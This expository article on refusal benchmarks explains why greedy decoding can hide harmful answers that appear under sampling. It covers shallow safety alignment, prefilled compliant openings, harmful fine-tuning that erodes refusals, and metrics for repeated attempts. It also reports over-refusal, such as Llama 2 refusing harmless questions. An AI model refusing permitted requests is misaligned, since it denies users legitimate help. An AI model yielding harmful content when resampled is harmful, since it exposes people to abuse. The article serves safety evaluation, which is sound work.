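# Measuring language model refusals: one greedy answer compared with repeated sampling

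## How a refusal benchmark turns one answer per prompt into a score

A refusal benchmark measures how often a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, declines requests that its developer does not want it to carry out. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with fraud, harassment or weapons, and a benchmark checks how well that training worked. An evaluator sends the model a fixed list of such requests, decides whether each answer is a refusal, and reports a percentage. Researchers use these percentages to compare models and to test whether a new attack or defence makes a difference.

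Many benchmarks collect one answer per request and generate it with a deterministic rule. Deployed chatbots usually generate answers with some randomness, so two people who type the same request can get different answers. The effect of this randomness on the score depends on how a model produces an answer.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that models work with pieces because new words keep turning up however large the vocabulary grows, and because some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, do not put spaces between words.

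At each step, the model takes in the user's prompt and any answer text generated so far, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. In their textbook's chapter on language models, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A rule then picks one token, which is added to the text. The process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

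Greedy decoding picks the most likely token every time, here "all". It looks only one step ahead, so the finished text may not be the most probable overall. It involves no randomness, so the same probabilities always lead to the same answer. Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners do not generally use it with large language models, because the text is generic and often repetitive. The usual method is sampling, which draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling would pick "your" about 15 times in 100. Each token affects all the probabilities after it, so an answer that starts with a different word can go on to say something completely different.

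Evaluators and developers can adjust how random the draw is. The main control is temperature, written T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i and q<sub>i</sub> is the probability that sampling picks it. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Temperatures below 1 widen the gaps between tokens, and temperatures above 1 narrow them. As T approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature zero".

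Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1. The odds are 9 to 1, and a temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, so sampling picks the weaker token about 1.2% of the time. At T = 2 the odds shrink to 3 to 1, and sampling picks it 25% of the time. With the same model and prompt, the weaker token is therefore about twenty times as frequent at T = 2 as at T = 0.5, and greedy decoding never picks it.

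A second control, truncation, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Each of the tens of thousands of poor candidates has a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to derail a text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) show GPT-2 continuing a news story about unicorns in the Andes and, with unrestricted sampling, drifting into gibberish about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p adapts by keeping more tokens when many are suitable and fewer when one dominates, whereas a fixed k cuts off good candidates in the first case and lets in bad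 ones in the second.

Temperature can change which tokens truncation removes. With the same two tokens at 0.9 and 0.1 and a top-p threshold of 0.8, the more likely token reaches the threshold alone at T = 1. The other token is removed, so sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding at that step. If the system applies a temperature of 2 before truncation, the more likely token's probability falls to 0.75, so both tokens remain and the less likely one has a 25% chance of being sampled.

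### What happens in a benchmark run

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) assembled 440 unsafe requests for *SORRY-Bench*, ten for each of 44 topics, from fraud and self-harm to unqualified legal advice. They gave each request once to each of 56 models, usually capping the answer at 1,024 tokens. A smaller language model they had trained on human labels then classified every answer as fulfilling or refusing the request. Each tested model's score is the share of requests it fulfilled. GPT-4o scored 30%, or roughly 132 of the 440 requests, and Llama-3-70b scored 35%, while Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 scored below 10%.

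Other benchmarks vary the parts but keep the order: prompts, answers, labels, percentage. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built theirs mainly to test attacks, that is, ways of rewording or padding a request so that the model no longer refuses it. Their list has 510 harmful behaviours. For a behaviour y and a set of N test prompts x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub> designed to bring it out, they define the attack success rate as

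$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where f(x<sub>i</sub>) is the model's answer to prompt x<sub>i</sub>, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The notation has an assumption in it. It treats the answer as a function of the prompt, one prompt in and one text out, and that holds only if the model decodes greedily. Under sampling, f(x<sub>i</sub>) would be a random draw, and so would the score.

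Seemingly minor settings can change the score. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model may generate could alone shift the success rate by up to 30% when the classifier simply searched for set phrases. They set a standard limit of 512 tokens.

### Refusals, non-refusals and harmful responses

A refusal is an answer that declines to carry out the central request. Any other answer is a non-refusal. A harmful response is a non-refusal in which the judge finds harmful help or content. The judge labels the answers and can be a person, a language model, or a program that looks for certain words.

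Suppose someone asks a model for an insulting note to pin on a neighbour's door. "I won't write that, but I can help you with a polite one" is a refusal. A page of insults is a non-refusal, and most judges would call it harmful. "Your hedge is too tall" is also a non-refusal, because the model has written a note, but it seems harmless. The model might also give a hedged answer that neither declines nor helps, such as "Neighbours have always had disputes, and people have settled them in many ways." Under the definitions above, this is a non-refusal with no harmful content.

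Published benchmarks do not all treat it that way. *SORRY-Bench*, by Xie and colleagues, counts an answer as fulfilment only if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request, and counts everything else as refusal. The remark about fences is therefore a refusal, although it has no refusing words in it. *Persistent Personas* (2025) counts an answer as a refusal only if it explicitly states that the model will not or cannot do the task. It treats a digressive answer as an attempt to respond, so the same remark is a non-refusal. A model that tends to digress would appear to refuse more often under *SORRY-Bench* than under *Persistent Personas*, even for the same answers.

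Answers that apologise and then comply are also hard to classify. If the model says "I'm sorry" and then writes the abusive note, Xie and colleagues count the answer as fulfilment, but a program that searches for stock apologies will count it as a refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) added a middle category, partial refusal. Its example is an answer that calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time there. An answer that only offers alternatives is a full refusal in this scheme. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly counts a polite explanation that redirects the user as a refusal.

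Some researchers avoid squeezing everything into one label by asking two questions of each answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave every answer a refusal score, from a list of typical phrases, and a separate safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. More recently Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, had a panel of three judge models label refusal and harmfulness separately, with two votes out of three deciding. Two labels cost little more than one, and they keep the rhyme about the hedge apart from the page of abuse. (How often judges simply get a label wrong is another matter.)

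A high refusal rate is desirable only when the requests deserve refusal. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, along with 200 unsafe ones. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal substances. With its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, the model fully refused 38% of the safe questions. Refusing safe requests is called over-refusal. A benchmark made up only of harmful prompts cannot detect it, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

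### Why evaluators take the greedy answer

In March 2025, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues reported in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that greedy decoding was the dominant setup in tests of how well models withstand attacks. Xie and colleagues also take one answer per prompt, but for most models they sample it at a temperature of 0.7.

One reason to use a single greedy answer per prompt is to save work. Mazeika and colleagues write that they assume greedy decoding "to improve evaluation efficiency", following earlier work. Their comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. With ten answers per test prompt instead of one, they would have had to generate and judge ten times as many texts.

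Greedy decoding also makes results easier to compare across papers. *HarmBench* counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers on automated attacks, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the methods. With greedy decoding, researchers don't have to agree on a temperature, truncation threshold or number of samples. Later teams can adopt the same convention, as Arditi and colleagues did when they took both greedy decoding and the 512-token limit from *HarmBench*.

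Evaluators also want repeatable results, so Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make the responses deterministic. In practice, this makes them only nearly deterministic. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues report sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

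The answers can differ because computers round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can decide which one the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change an answer. With software that keeps the order of operations constant, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with an improved version of that software.

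This remaining variation probably matters little for a refusal benchmark. Howard and colleagues note that a few tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing, and the texts in the Feynman experiment diverged much later than that. A rounding difference could still flip the label of a prompt for which a refusing and a complying first word are almost equally likely, but a typical list probably contains few such prompts.

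A greedy score is useful to evaluators because it takes little compute, can be compared with other scores, and is nearly repeatable. These advantages are unrelated to the people who will use the model. Beyer and colleagues object that greedy decoding does not match practical chatbots, which sample. Suppose a benchmark records a greedy refusal for a prompt, and a thousand users then send that prompt to the deployed model. The benchmark's entry is the same whether all thousand get a refusal or fifty get what they asked for. It is therefore unclear how much an evaluator can learn from one greedy answer about the answers users will get.

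## Why a model can refuse on its most likely path and still answer when sampled

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, however small its lead. Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request only with "I can't" or "Sure", each a single token. Greedy decoding picks "I can't" whether its probability is 0.99 or 0.6, and the benchmark records the same refusal. Sampling at T = 1 would begin with "Sure" in about 1 of 100 answers in the first case and 40 of 100 in the second.

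A lower temperature reduces both figures, but very unequally. At T = 0.5, the first prompt would produce "Sure" about once in 9,800 answers, while the second would still produce it 31 times in 100. An evaluator who has only the two greedy refusals cannot tell these prompts apart.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a near tie. After "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with probability 0.499, so greedy decoding writes "eggs" every time, barring rounding errors. The paper argues that deterministic tests systematically underestimate rare unsafe answers. When the model refuses a prompt under greedy decoding, the test records a non-refusal rate of zero, which is either correct or too low. When the model answers the prompt, any error is an overestimate.

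### How wording splits the probability

The most likely token can have less than half of the probability. Suppose one refusal opening, "I can't", has probability 0.4, and five compliant openings, "Sure", "Here", "To", "The" and "First", have 0.12 each. Greedy decoding always refuses, because 0.4 is larger than 0.12. But the compliant openings add up to 0.6, so about 60% of answers sampled at T = 1 start to comply. This share is 47% at T = 0.7 and 73% at T = 2.

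Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, whereas a user's chance of getting a compliant answer under sampling depends on the total probability of all the compliant wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described the same problem in multiple-choice tests in *Surface Form Competition*. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it ranked "USA" above "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it ranked "Canada" higher, because the rarer spelling had only a small share of the right answer's probability. They point out that this does little harm when a model writes freely, as long as most of the probability goes to valid answers, however they are worded. The same holds for refusals under sampling, because it doesn't matter which refusal comes up.

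Greedy decoding can also overstate how often a model answers when the probability of refusing is split among several openings. Suppose "Sure" has probability 0.4 and three refusal openings, "I can't", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", have 0.2 each. Greedy decoding always complies, so the benchmark counts the prompt as a complete failure, although about 60% of sampled answers start to refuse.

The first example seems closer to how the Llama models behave. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, took 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from a multiple-choice test, removed the answer options, and sampled ten answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B. Of the refusals, 99.5% began with "I", compared with 1.7% of the other answers, which most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). In Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of refusals began with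 "I" or "As", as in "As a language model".

These percentages pool thousands of questions, so they don't prove that compliant openings compete within a single question. Llama might begin nearly every answer to one question with "The" and nearly every answer to another with "To". *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports first-token probabilities taken directly from Llama 3 8B. On harmful requests "I" averaged 0.95, while on harmless ones the leading token, "Here", averaged only 0.26. These are also averages over requests, so "I" could be far less likely on some harmful requests. If refusals do share one opening while compliant answers spread over many, greedy decoding will tend to hide non-refusals in these models more often than it exaggerates them.

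### From openings to whole answers

A judge labels whole answers, so the non-refusal probability p of a prompt x is a sum over complete texts:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{N}} P(y \mid x), \qquad P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here 𝒩 is the set of all answers that count as non-refusals. The probability of an answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures refusals instead, by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal openings such as "I cannot" and "It is not appropriate". This accounts for probability being split among different wordings, but it misses any refusal whose opening is not on the list. Nobody can list all possible answers, so evaluators estimate p by drawing samples.

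Greedy decoding produces one of these texts, and it need not be the most likely one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the greedy sequence has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Choosing the second most likely token at the second step leads to a more likely sequence, because that choice changes all the probabilities that follow.

Greedy decoding can return a refusal even when the most likely complete answer is compliant. Suppose a model's answer starts with "I" with probability 0.55 and "Sure" with probability 0.45. "I" leads to several differently worded refusals, the most common of which follows 40% of the time, while "Sure" leads to one particular compliant text 90% of the time. Greedy decoding starts with "I" and returns a refusal whose probability is 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. The most likely complete answer is the compliant text, at 0.45 × 0.9 =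 0.405, yet 55% of samples refuse. A better search for the single most likely answer would therefore not fix the benchmark, since here it would return the compliant text even though the model usually refuses.

The single most likely sequence is often a poor guide to typical behaviour. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but no one would expect to see it. In an example from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the top token has a probability of a little over 0.4 at every step, so a random draw follows the greedy path for ten steps only about once in 5,900 attempts.

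Samples almost never match the greedy text word for word, but this hardly affects a refusal benchmark because many different texts count as refusals. The sampled refusal rate depends on how the total probability is divided between refusing and non-refusing texts, and in many models the first few tokens largely determine that split.

### Why the first tokens matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

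They then supplied the opening of the answer and let the base models continue. When left to write the whole answer, the Llama base model produced harmful content for 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model for 85.4%. When the answer already began "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, but they seldom started one.

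Safety training seems mainly to affect the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared the trained model's probabilities with the base model's at each token in a set of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. When they made the trained models start with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Random sampling can have the same effect by chance. If the sampled tokens don't begin a refusal, the model can continue along a path where safety training has changed its probabilities little.

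There are two possible reasons why a model that refuses on its most likely path can still answer when sampled. First, people who write training examples rarely write an answer that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, so the model is trained on few examples of this change. Second, later training rewards or penalises answers that the model generates itself. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the training rarely covers what follows a compliant opening.

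Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training changes a model's weights. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability two Llama base models gave to each next token of both responses. For both, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, so the base models tended to continue whichever response had begun. If a model can already predict the later tokens of a refusal, training has little to correct there and mostly changes how the model predicts the opening tokens.

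Lyu and colleagues also prove that if the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its output probabilities, which tells training how to adjust the weights, is smaller than C√(2ε) for some constant C. The bound is useful when ε is tiny, but the measured probabilities levelled off at roughly 0.5, where the bound is C and guarantees no reduction. They therefore treat the data as support for a softer version of their assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different explanation for why safety training is concentrated in the opening of an answer. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that control them receive corrections from many parts of the answer, whereas a late token contributes only to its own prediction. Both explanations could be right, and either would produce this concentration.

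In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the early choice visible by instructing Llama-3.1-8B to write a decision, COMPLY or REFUSE, before each reply. They drew twelve samples for each of 104 harmful requests at a range of decoding settings. Only a few samples switched to COMPLY, but a judge model rated about two-thirds of those harmful, compared with almost none of the samples that kept REFUSE. After they trained the model specifically on this decision, samples almost never switched to COMPLY.

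The early choice does not fully determine the reply, though. When Ma and colleagues forced the label to COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones still gave mostly safe replies. Training had changed how the models wrote the reply as well as how they chose the label. The 60% in the first split-wording example therefore covers answers that start to comply, some of which may still turn into refusals.

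When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, sampling can produce a different line of reasoning each time, and each may make a refusal more or less likely. The non-refusal probability is then an average over all those lines of reasoning, while greedy decoding follows only one. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal refusal signal through the reasoning text. In reasoning models that did poorly on safety benchmarks, the signal dropped steeply over the last few tokens before the answer, while better-aligned models such as Phi and Qwen3-thinking showed little or no drop. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a training method for reasoning models that keeps the trained model's probabilities on safety prompts far from the base model's well beyond the opening.

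### When a sample leaves the usual opening

In the paper that introduced refusal-gated decoding, a method for keeping greedy refusals at high temperatures, Howard and colleagues also examined what happens inside a model when sampling departs from the greedy refusal. They first found that a simple linear classifier could predict whether the greedy answer would be a refusal from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before it began to answer. Given one prompt that the model refused and one that it did not, the classifier ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time on all seven models tested.

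The wording of a refusal takes shape late in the computation. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, or blocks, and researchers can convert the intermediate results into provisional token predictions. Howard and colleagues did this for 17 greedy refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks, at the point where the model was about to write "sorry". That word was not the leading prediction in any of the 17 refusals at block 18, but it was in all of them by block 23. The model also worded most of its refusals alike, beginning 87 of its 91 greedy refusals on a set of 100 harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I".

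The evidence does not show that the model has already decided to refuse before it writes anything, or that sampling can only vary the phrasing. The classifier learned to predict the greedy label, and a prompt with p = 0.01 can have the same greedy label as one with p = 0.4. Howard and colleagues say that their block-by-block readings do not identify the point that causes the refusal. The internal signal also seems to come in degrees, which a yes-or-no greedy label does not record. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the probability of the typical refusal token built up gradually from around layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, and rose higher for questions the model refused in most of its ten samples than for questions it never refused.

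On the 91 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused, Howard and colleagues drew eight samples per prompt at a temperature of 2 and compared each sample's first four tokens with those of the greedy answer. All four tokens matched in 57% of samples. Another 19% switched to a different opening on the researchers' list of known refusals, and the remaining 24% began in a way that matched nothing on the list.

Many of that 24% may still have been refusals. In a larger set of 10,190 samples per temperature, all on harmful prompts that the same model refused greedily, answers with a listed refusal opening fell from 72.5% at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2. Refusals with different wording rose from 23.1% to 45.2%, which offset most of that drop, while coherent non-refusals rose from 4.3% to 6.2%. Some of the reworded refusals don't include "I can't". In one, the assistant tells the user that it is there to give legal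 advice and that breaking into a house is illegal. An evaluator who counted every answer that didn't open with "I'm sorry, but I" as a failure to refuse would greatly exaggerate the effect of temperature.

Howard and colleagues also looked for signs that the reworded refusals were weaker inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, to find features that were more active when the model refused. One such feature was active at 56.1% of the first four token positions when a sample repeated the greedy opening, and at 26.3% when the sample used a different listed refusal opening. Comparison features unrelated to refusal hardly changed between T = 1 and T = 2.

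This might mean that a reworded refusal has less influence on the rest of the answer. But the researchers chose the features by comparing answers with and without typical refusal phrases, so part of the drop may reflect the missing phrases. The feature was also active at least once in about 79% of answers at every sampling temperature, which suggests that the signal becomes more intermittent at high temperatures but seldom disappears.

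A few refusals begin as if the model were going to help. Howard and colleagues found 31 of these among 8,512 greedy refusals from the seven models. In 29 of the 31, the model declined before giving any of the requested content, typically right after an offer to help. For example, one model offered help with creative writing and then declined to generate fake reviews.

### When training moves probability without changing the top token

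Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a model can become much less safe before its greedy answers change. This can happen when a customer fine-tunes a model, training it further on their own data, because harmful examples in that data can weaken its refusals. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that developers apply during safety training, before any fine-tuning, to limit how much later harmful training can change the model.

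*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* (ICML 2026) reports a failure of the Booster defence that it calls compliant leakage. After harmful fine-tuning, a model protected with Booster still looks safe under greedy decoding but gives harmful answers under sampling. Probability has shifted from refusal tokens to compliant ones, but a refusal token is still the most likely. According to the paper, Booster does not account for this shift because it considers the effect of only one training step, while the leakage builds up over many. The proposed remedy acts on the leakage throughout fine-tuning and consistently reduces harmful answers under sampling.

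The split-wording example shows how large such a hidden change could be. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the refusal opening has probability 0.95 and each of the five compliant openings has 0.01. After fine-tuning, the refusal has 0.4 and each compliant opening has 0.12. The share of samples that start to comply has risen from 5% to 60%, but the greedy answer is still a refusal. If further fine-tuning raises the compliant openings equally, the greedy answer will change only when each of them passes a probability of one-sixth, and by then about 83% of samples will start to comply.

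These numbers are invented, and the leakage was reported for one defence, but the arithmetic applies to any change that shifts probability gradually, including an ordinary model update. Two versions of a model can have the same greedy refusal score even if the newer one gives users harmful answers far more often.

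## Deciding what the refusal score should measure

Sampling would expose the difference between those two versions, but it doesn't produce a single replacement for the greedy score. The same set of sampled answers can show how often people get an answer in ordinary use, how often someone gets one by asking repeatedly, or how many harmful requests the model answers at least once. Which of two models ranks higher can depend on which of these is measured.

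Each measure summarises p, the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is a non-refusal. On a benchmark of 100 harmful prompts, a hypothetical Model A has p = 0 for 80 prompts, p = 0.1 for 15, and p = 0.9 for 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that Model A has only one way of refusing each prompt and one way of answering it, so greedy decoding returns whichever is more likely.

### Ordinary use: the greedy rate and the mean

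The greedy non-refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding. Model A answers the five prompts with p = 0.9 and refuses the rest, so its greedy rate is 5%. The mean non-refusal rate is the average of p over all N prompts:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

For Model A this is (15 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9)/100, or 6%.

The mean suits ordinary use, where each person asks once and takes the first answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) multiplies the mean by the number of requests to get an expected number of incidents. If users send 100,000 requests spread evenly over the prompts, Model A will answer about 6,000 of them, compared with the 5,000 calculated from the greedy rate.

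Real users send some requests more often than others. If half of the 100,000 requests were for the five prompts with p = 0.9, and the other half were spread over the remaining 95, Model A would answer about 46% of them. An evaluator who knows how often each request comes up can weight the average by those frequencies. Without weighting, the mean describes the benchmark's mix of prompts.

The evaluator also has to decide which answers count as incidents. Broadwater drew 100 answers to each of 90 prompts at temperature zero from two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3N and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When only harmful answers counted, Gemma had 4.25 times as many expected incidents as GPT-OSS. The ratio rose to 11.4 when harmless non-refusals also counted, then fell to 2.5 when gibberish was added, because about 6% of GPT-OSS's answers were incoherent and almost none of Gemma's were. Gibberish neither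 declines a request nor helps anyone, so an evaluator should report it separately.

### Bias and blindness are different faults

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, argues that testing each prompt once can misrepresent a model's safety, because the one answer may be a refusal to a prompt that the model sometimes answers, or a failure that rarely occurs. This is true of any single prompt, but over a whole benchmark the two errors cancel on average if the evaluator samples the answers, though they do not necessarily cancel if the evaluator decodes greedily.

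Greedy decoding in effect rounds each p to 0 or 1. For Model A, it rounds p down by 0.1 on 15 prompts, which takes 1.5 percentage points off the score, and up by 0.1 on 5 prompts, which adds 0.5 points, so the score is one point too low. Neither repeating the greedy test nor adding more prompts would correct this. A benchmark of 10,000 prompts in the same proportions would also give 5%.

The greedy rate can also be higher than the mean. Suppose Model B has p = 0 on 85 prompts, p = 0.1 on 5 and p = 0.9 on 10. Its greedy rate is 10%, but its mean is (5 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9)/100, or 9.5%, because rounding down removes 0.5 points and rounding up adds 1. Differences in both directions also occur with real models. Howard and colleagues found that sampling at a temperature of 2 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on the unsafe *XSTest* prompts from 86.0% to 81.6% but raised Gemma-4-E2B's from 83.5% to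 85.1%.

Drawing one random sample per prompt avoids this bias. Each label is a non-refusal with probability p, so the expected share of non-refusals equals the mean of p at the temperature used. A single pass over Model A's 100 prompts might give 4% or 9% by chance, but many passes would average 6%. The *SORRY-Bench* scores sampled at a temperature of 0.7 are therefore free of this bias as estimates for that temperature.

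One sample per prompt cannot show which prompts the model refuses only some of the time. In a typical pass, Model A answers one or two of the 15 prompts with p = 0.1 and four or five of those with p = 0.9. It refuses about 14 of these 20 prompts, and those refusals look exactly like its refusals of the 80 prompts it never answers. A model that always answered six prompts and always refused the other 94 would have the same expected score.

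A second sample per prompt begins to distinguish the two cases. Two independent answers to the same prompt get different labels with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. Model A's answers would get different labels on an average of 3.6 prompts, while the all-or-nothing model's answers would never differ in label.

To estimate the mean, the evaluator should average the labels for each prompt. Extra samples are of little use if the evaluator takes a majority vote instead. A prompt with p = 0.1 nearly always gets a majority of refusals, so voting over many samples would put Model A back at 5% and Model B at 10%. Larsen tests how reliable a single answer is by comparing it with the majority label, so a greedy refusal can count as correct for a prompt that the model answers one time in ten.

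Looking only at the prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding is also one-sided. Sampled non-refusals on those prompts, called residual non-refusals, can show that the greedy score is too low but not that it is too high. For example, Model B refuses 90 prompts under greedy decoding and answers five of them one time in ten when sampled. A residual measure would therefore suggest that its greedy score is too low, even though that score is higher than the mean.

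### A user who tries again

Someone who gets a refusal can often press a button to regenerate the answer. If the k answers are independent draws, the chance that all of them are refusals is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The expected any-of-k rate, the share of prompts with at least one non-refusal among k sampled answers, is therefore

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

With k = 1, the any-of-k rate is the mean non-refusal rate. With k = 10, a prompt with p = 0.1 produces at least one non-refusal 65% of the time, and a prompt with p = 0.9 almost always does. Model A's any-of-10 rate is (15 × 0.65 + 5)/100, or about 15%, two and a half times its mean.

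Model B looks worse than Model A for up to six tries. From the seventh try on, Model A looks worse because it eventually complies with more prompts. At k = 10, the rates are 14.8% for Model A and 13.3% for Model B. Both rankings are valid because someone who asks once and someone who asks ten times face different risks.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the mean a one-shot rate and any-of-k "Top 1 of K". In their tests of two Llama 2 models, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% at most decoding settings, while the Top 1 of K rate for 49 tries rose with temperature. They also warn that researchers use "Top-1" inconsistently. Some count a prompt as a success if at least one attempt on it succeeds, while others report the success rate of the single best attack across all prompts, so a published rate should come with its formula.

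An evaluator who has drawn more than k answers per prompt can use all of them. If c of n answers to a prompt are non-refusals, the estimated chance that k tries include at least one is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain only refusals. *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures* (2025) gives this formula for a test that allows a model several attempts to diagnose an error. With 2 non-refusals in 20 answers and k = 10, the formula gives 76%. Putting p = 2/20 into the formula for A<sub>k</sub> instead gives 65%, and this shortcut is too low on average. When n = k, the first formula gives 1 if any answer was a non-refusal and 0 otherwise.

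### How many prompts pass a threshold

Some questions concern the number of weak spots. A developer deciding which requests to cover in further safety training may want to know how many of them the model answers at least half the time, or at least one time in a hundred. The measure for this is the share of prompts whose p is at or above a threshold τ:

$$S(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i \ge \tau]$$

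where **1**[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. At τ = 0.5 the share is 5% for Model A and 10% for Model B. At τ = 0.01 it is 20% for Model A and 15% for Model B.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, introduced this measure as Cover@τ for mathematics problems, where a high p is desirable. They compare a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a mean of 50%. If the problems were harmful requests, ten tries at each would get an answer to nearly all of them from the first model, but to only half of them from the second.

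Plotted against τ, the share contains the other measures. Dragoi and colleagues prove that the area under the curve equals the mean. Model A's curve has a height of 20% up to τ = 0.1, then 5% up to τ = 0.9, so the area is 0.1 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%. They also prove that any-of-k is a weighted average of the same curve:

$$A_k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,S(\tau)\,d\tau$$

When k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight, so thresholds below 0.1 get 10% of the total. When k = 10, they get 65%. Model A overtakes Model B as the number of tries grows because its curve is higher below 0.1, where the weight shifts, and lower above 0.1. If one model's curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its any-of-k rate is at least as high for every k. When the curves cross, the ranking can depend on k.

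As k grows without limit, any-of-k approaches the share of prompts with p above 0, which is 20% for Model A. This is the worst case for the benchmark, since it counts every prompt that can fail at all. The figure is hard to interpret for a real model because, without truncation, every token has some chance of being sampled, so no harmful prompt has a p of exactly 0. The 80 safe prompts in the example stand for prompts whose p is too small to matter. An evaluator who sets a threshold, such as one in a thousand, has to specify what "too small" means.

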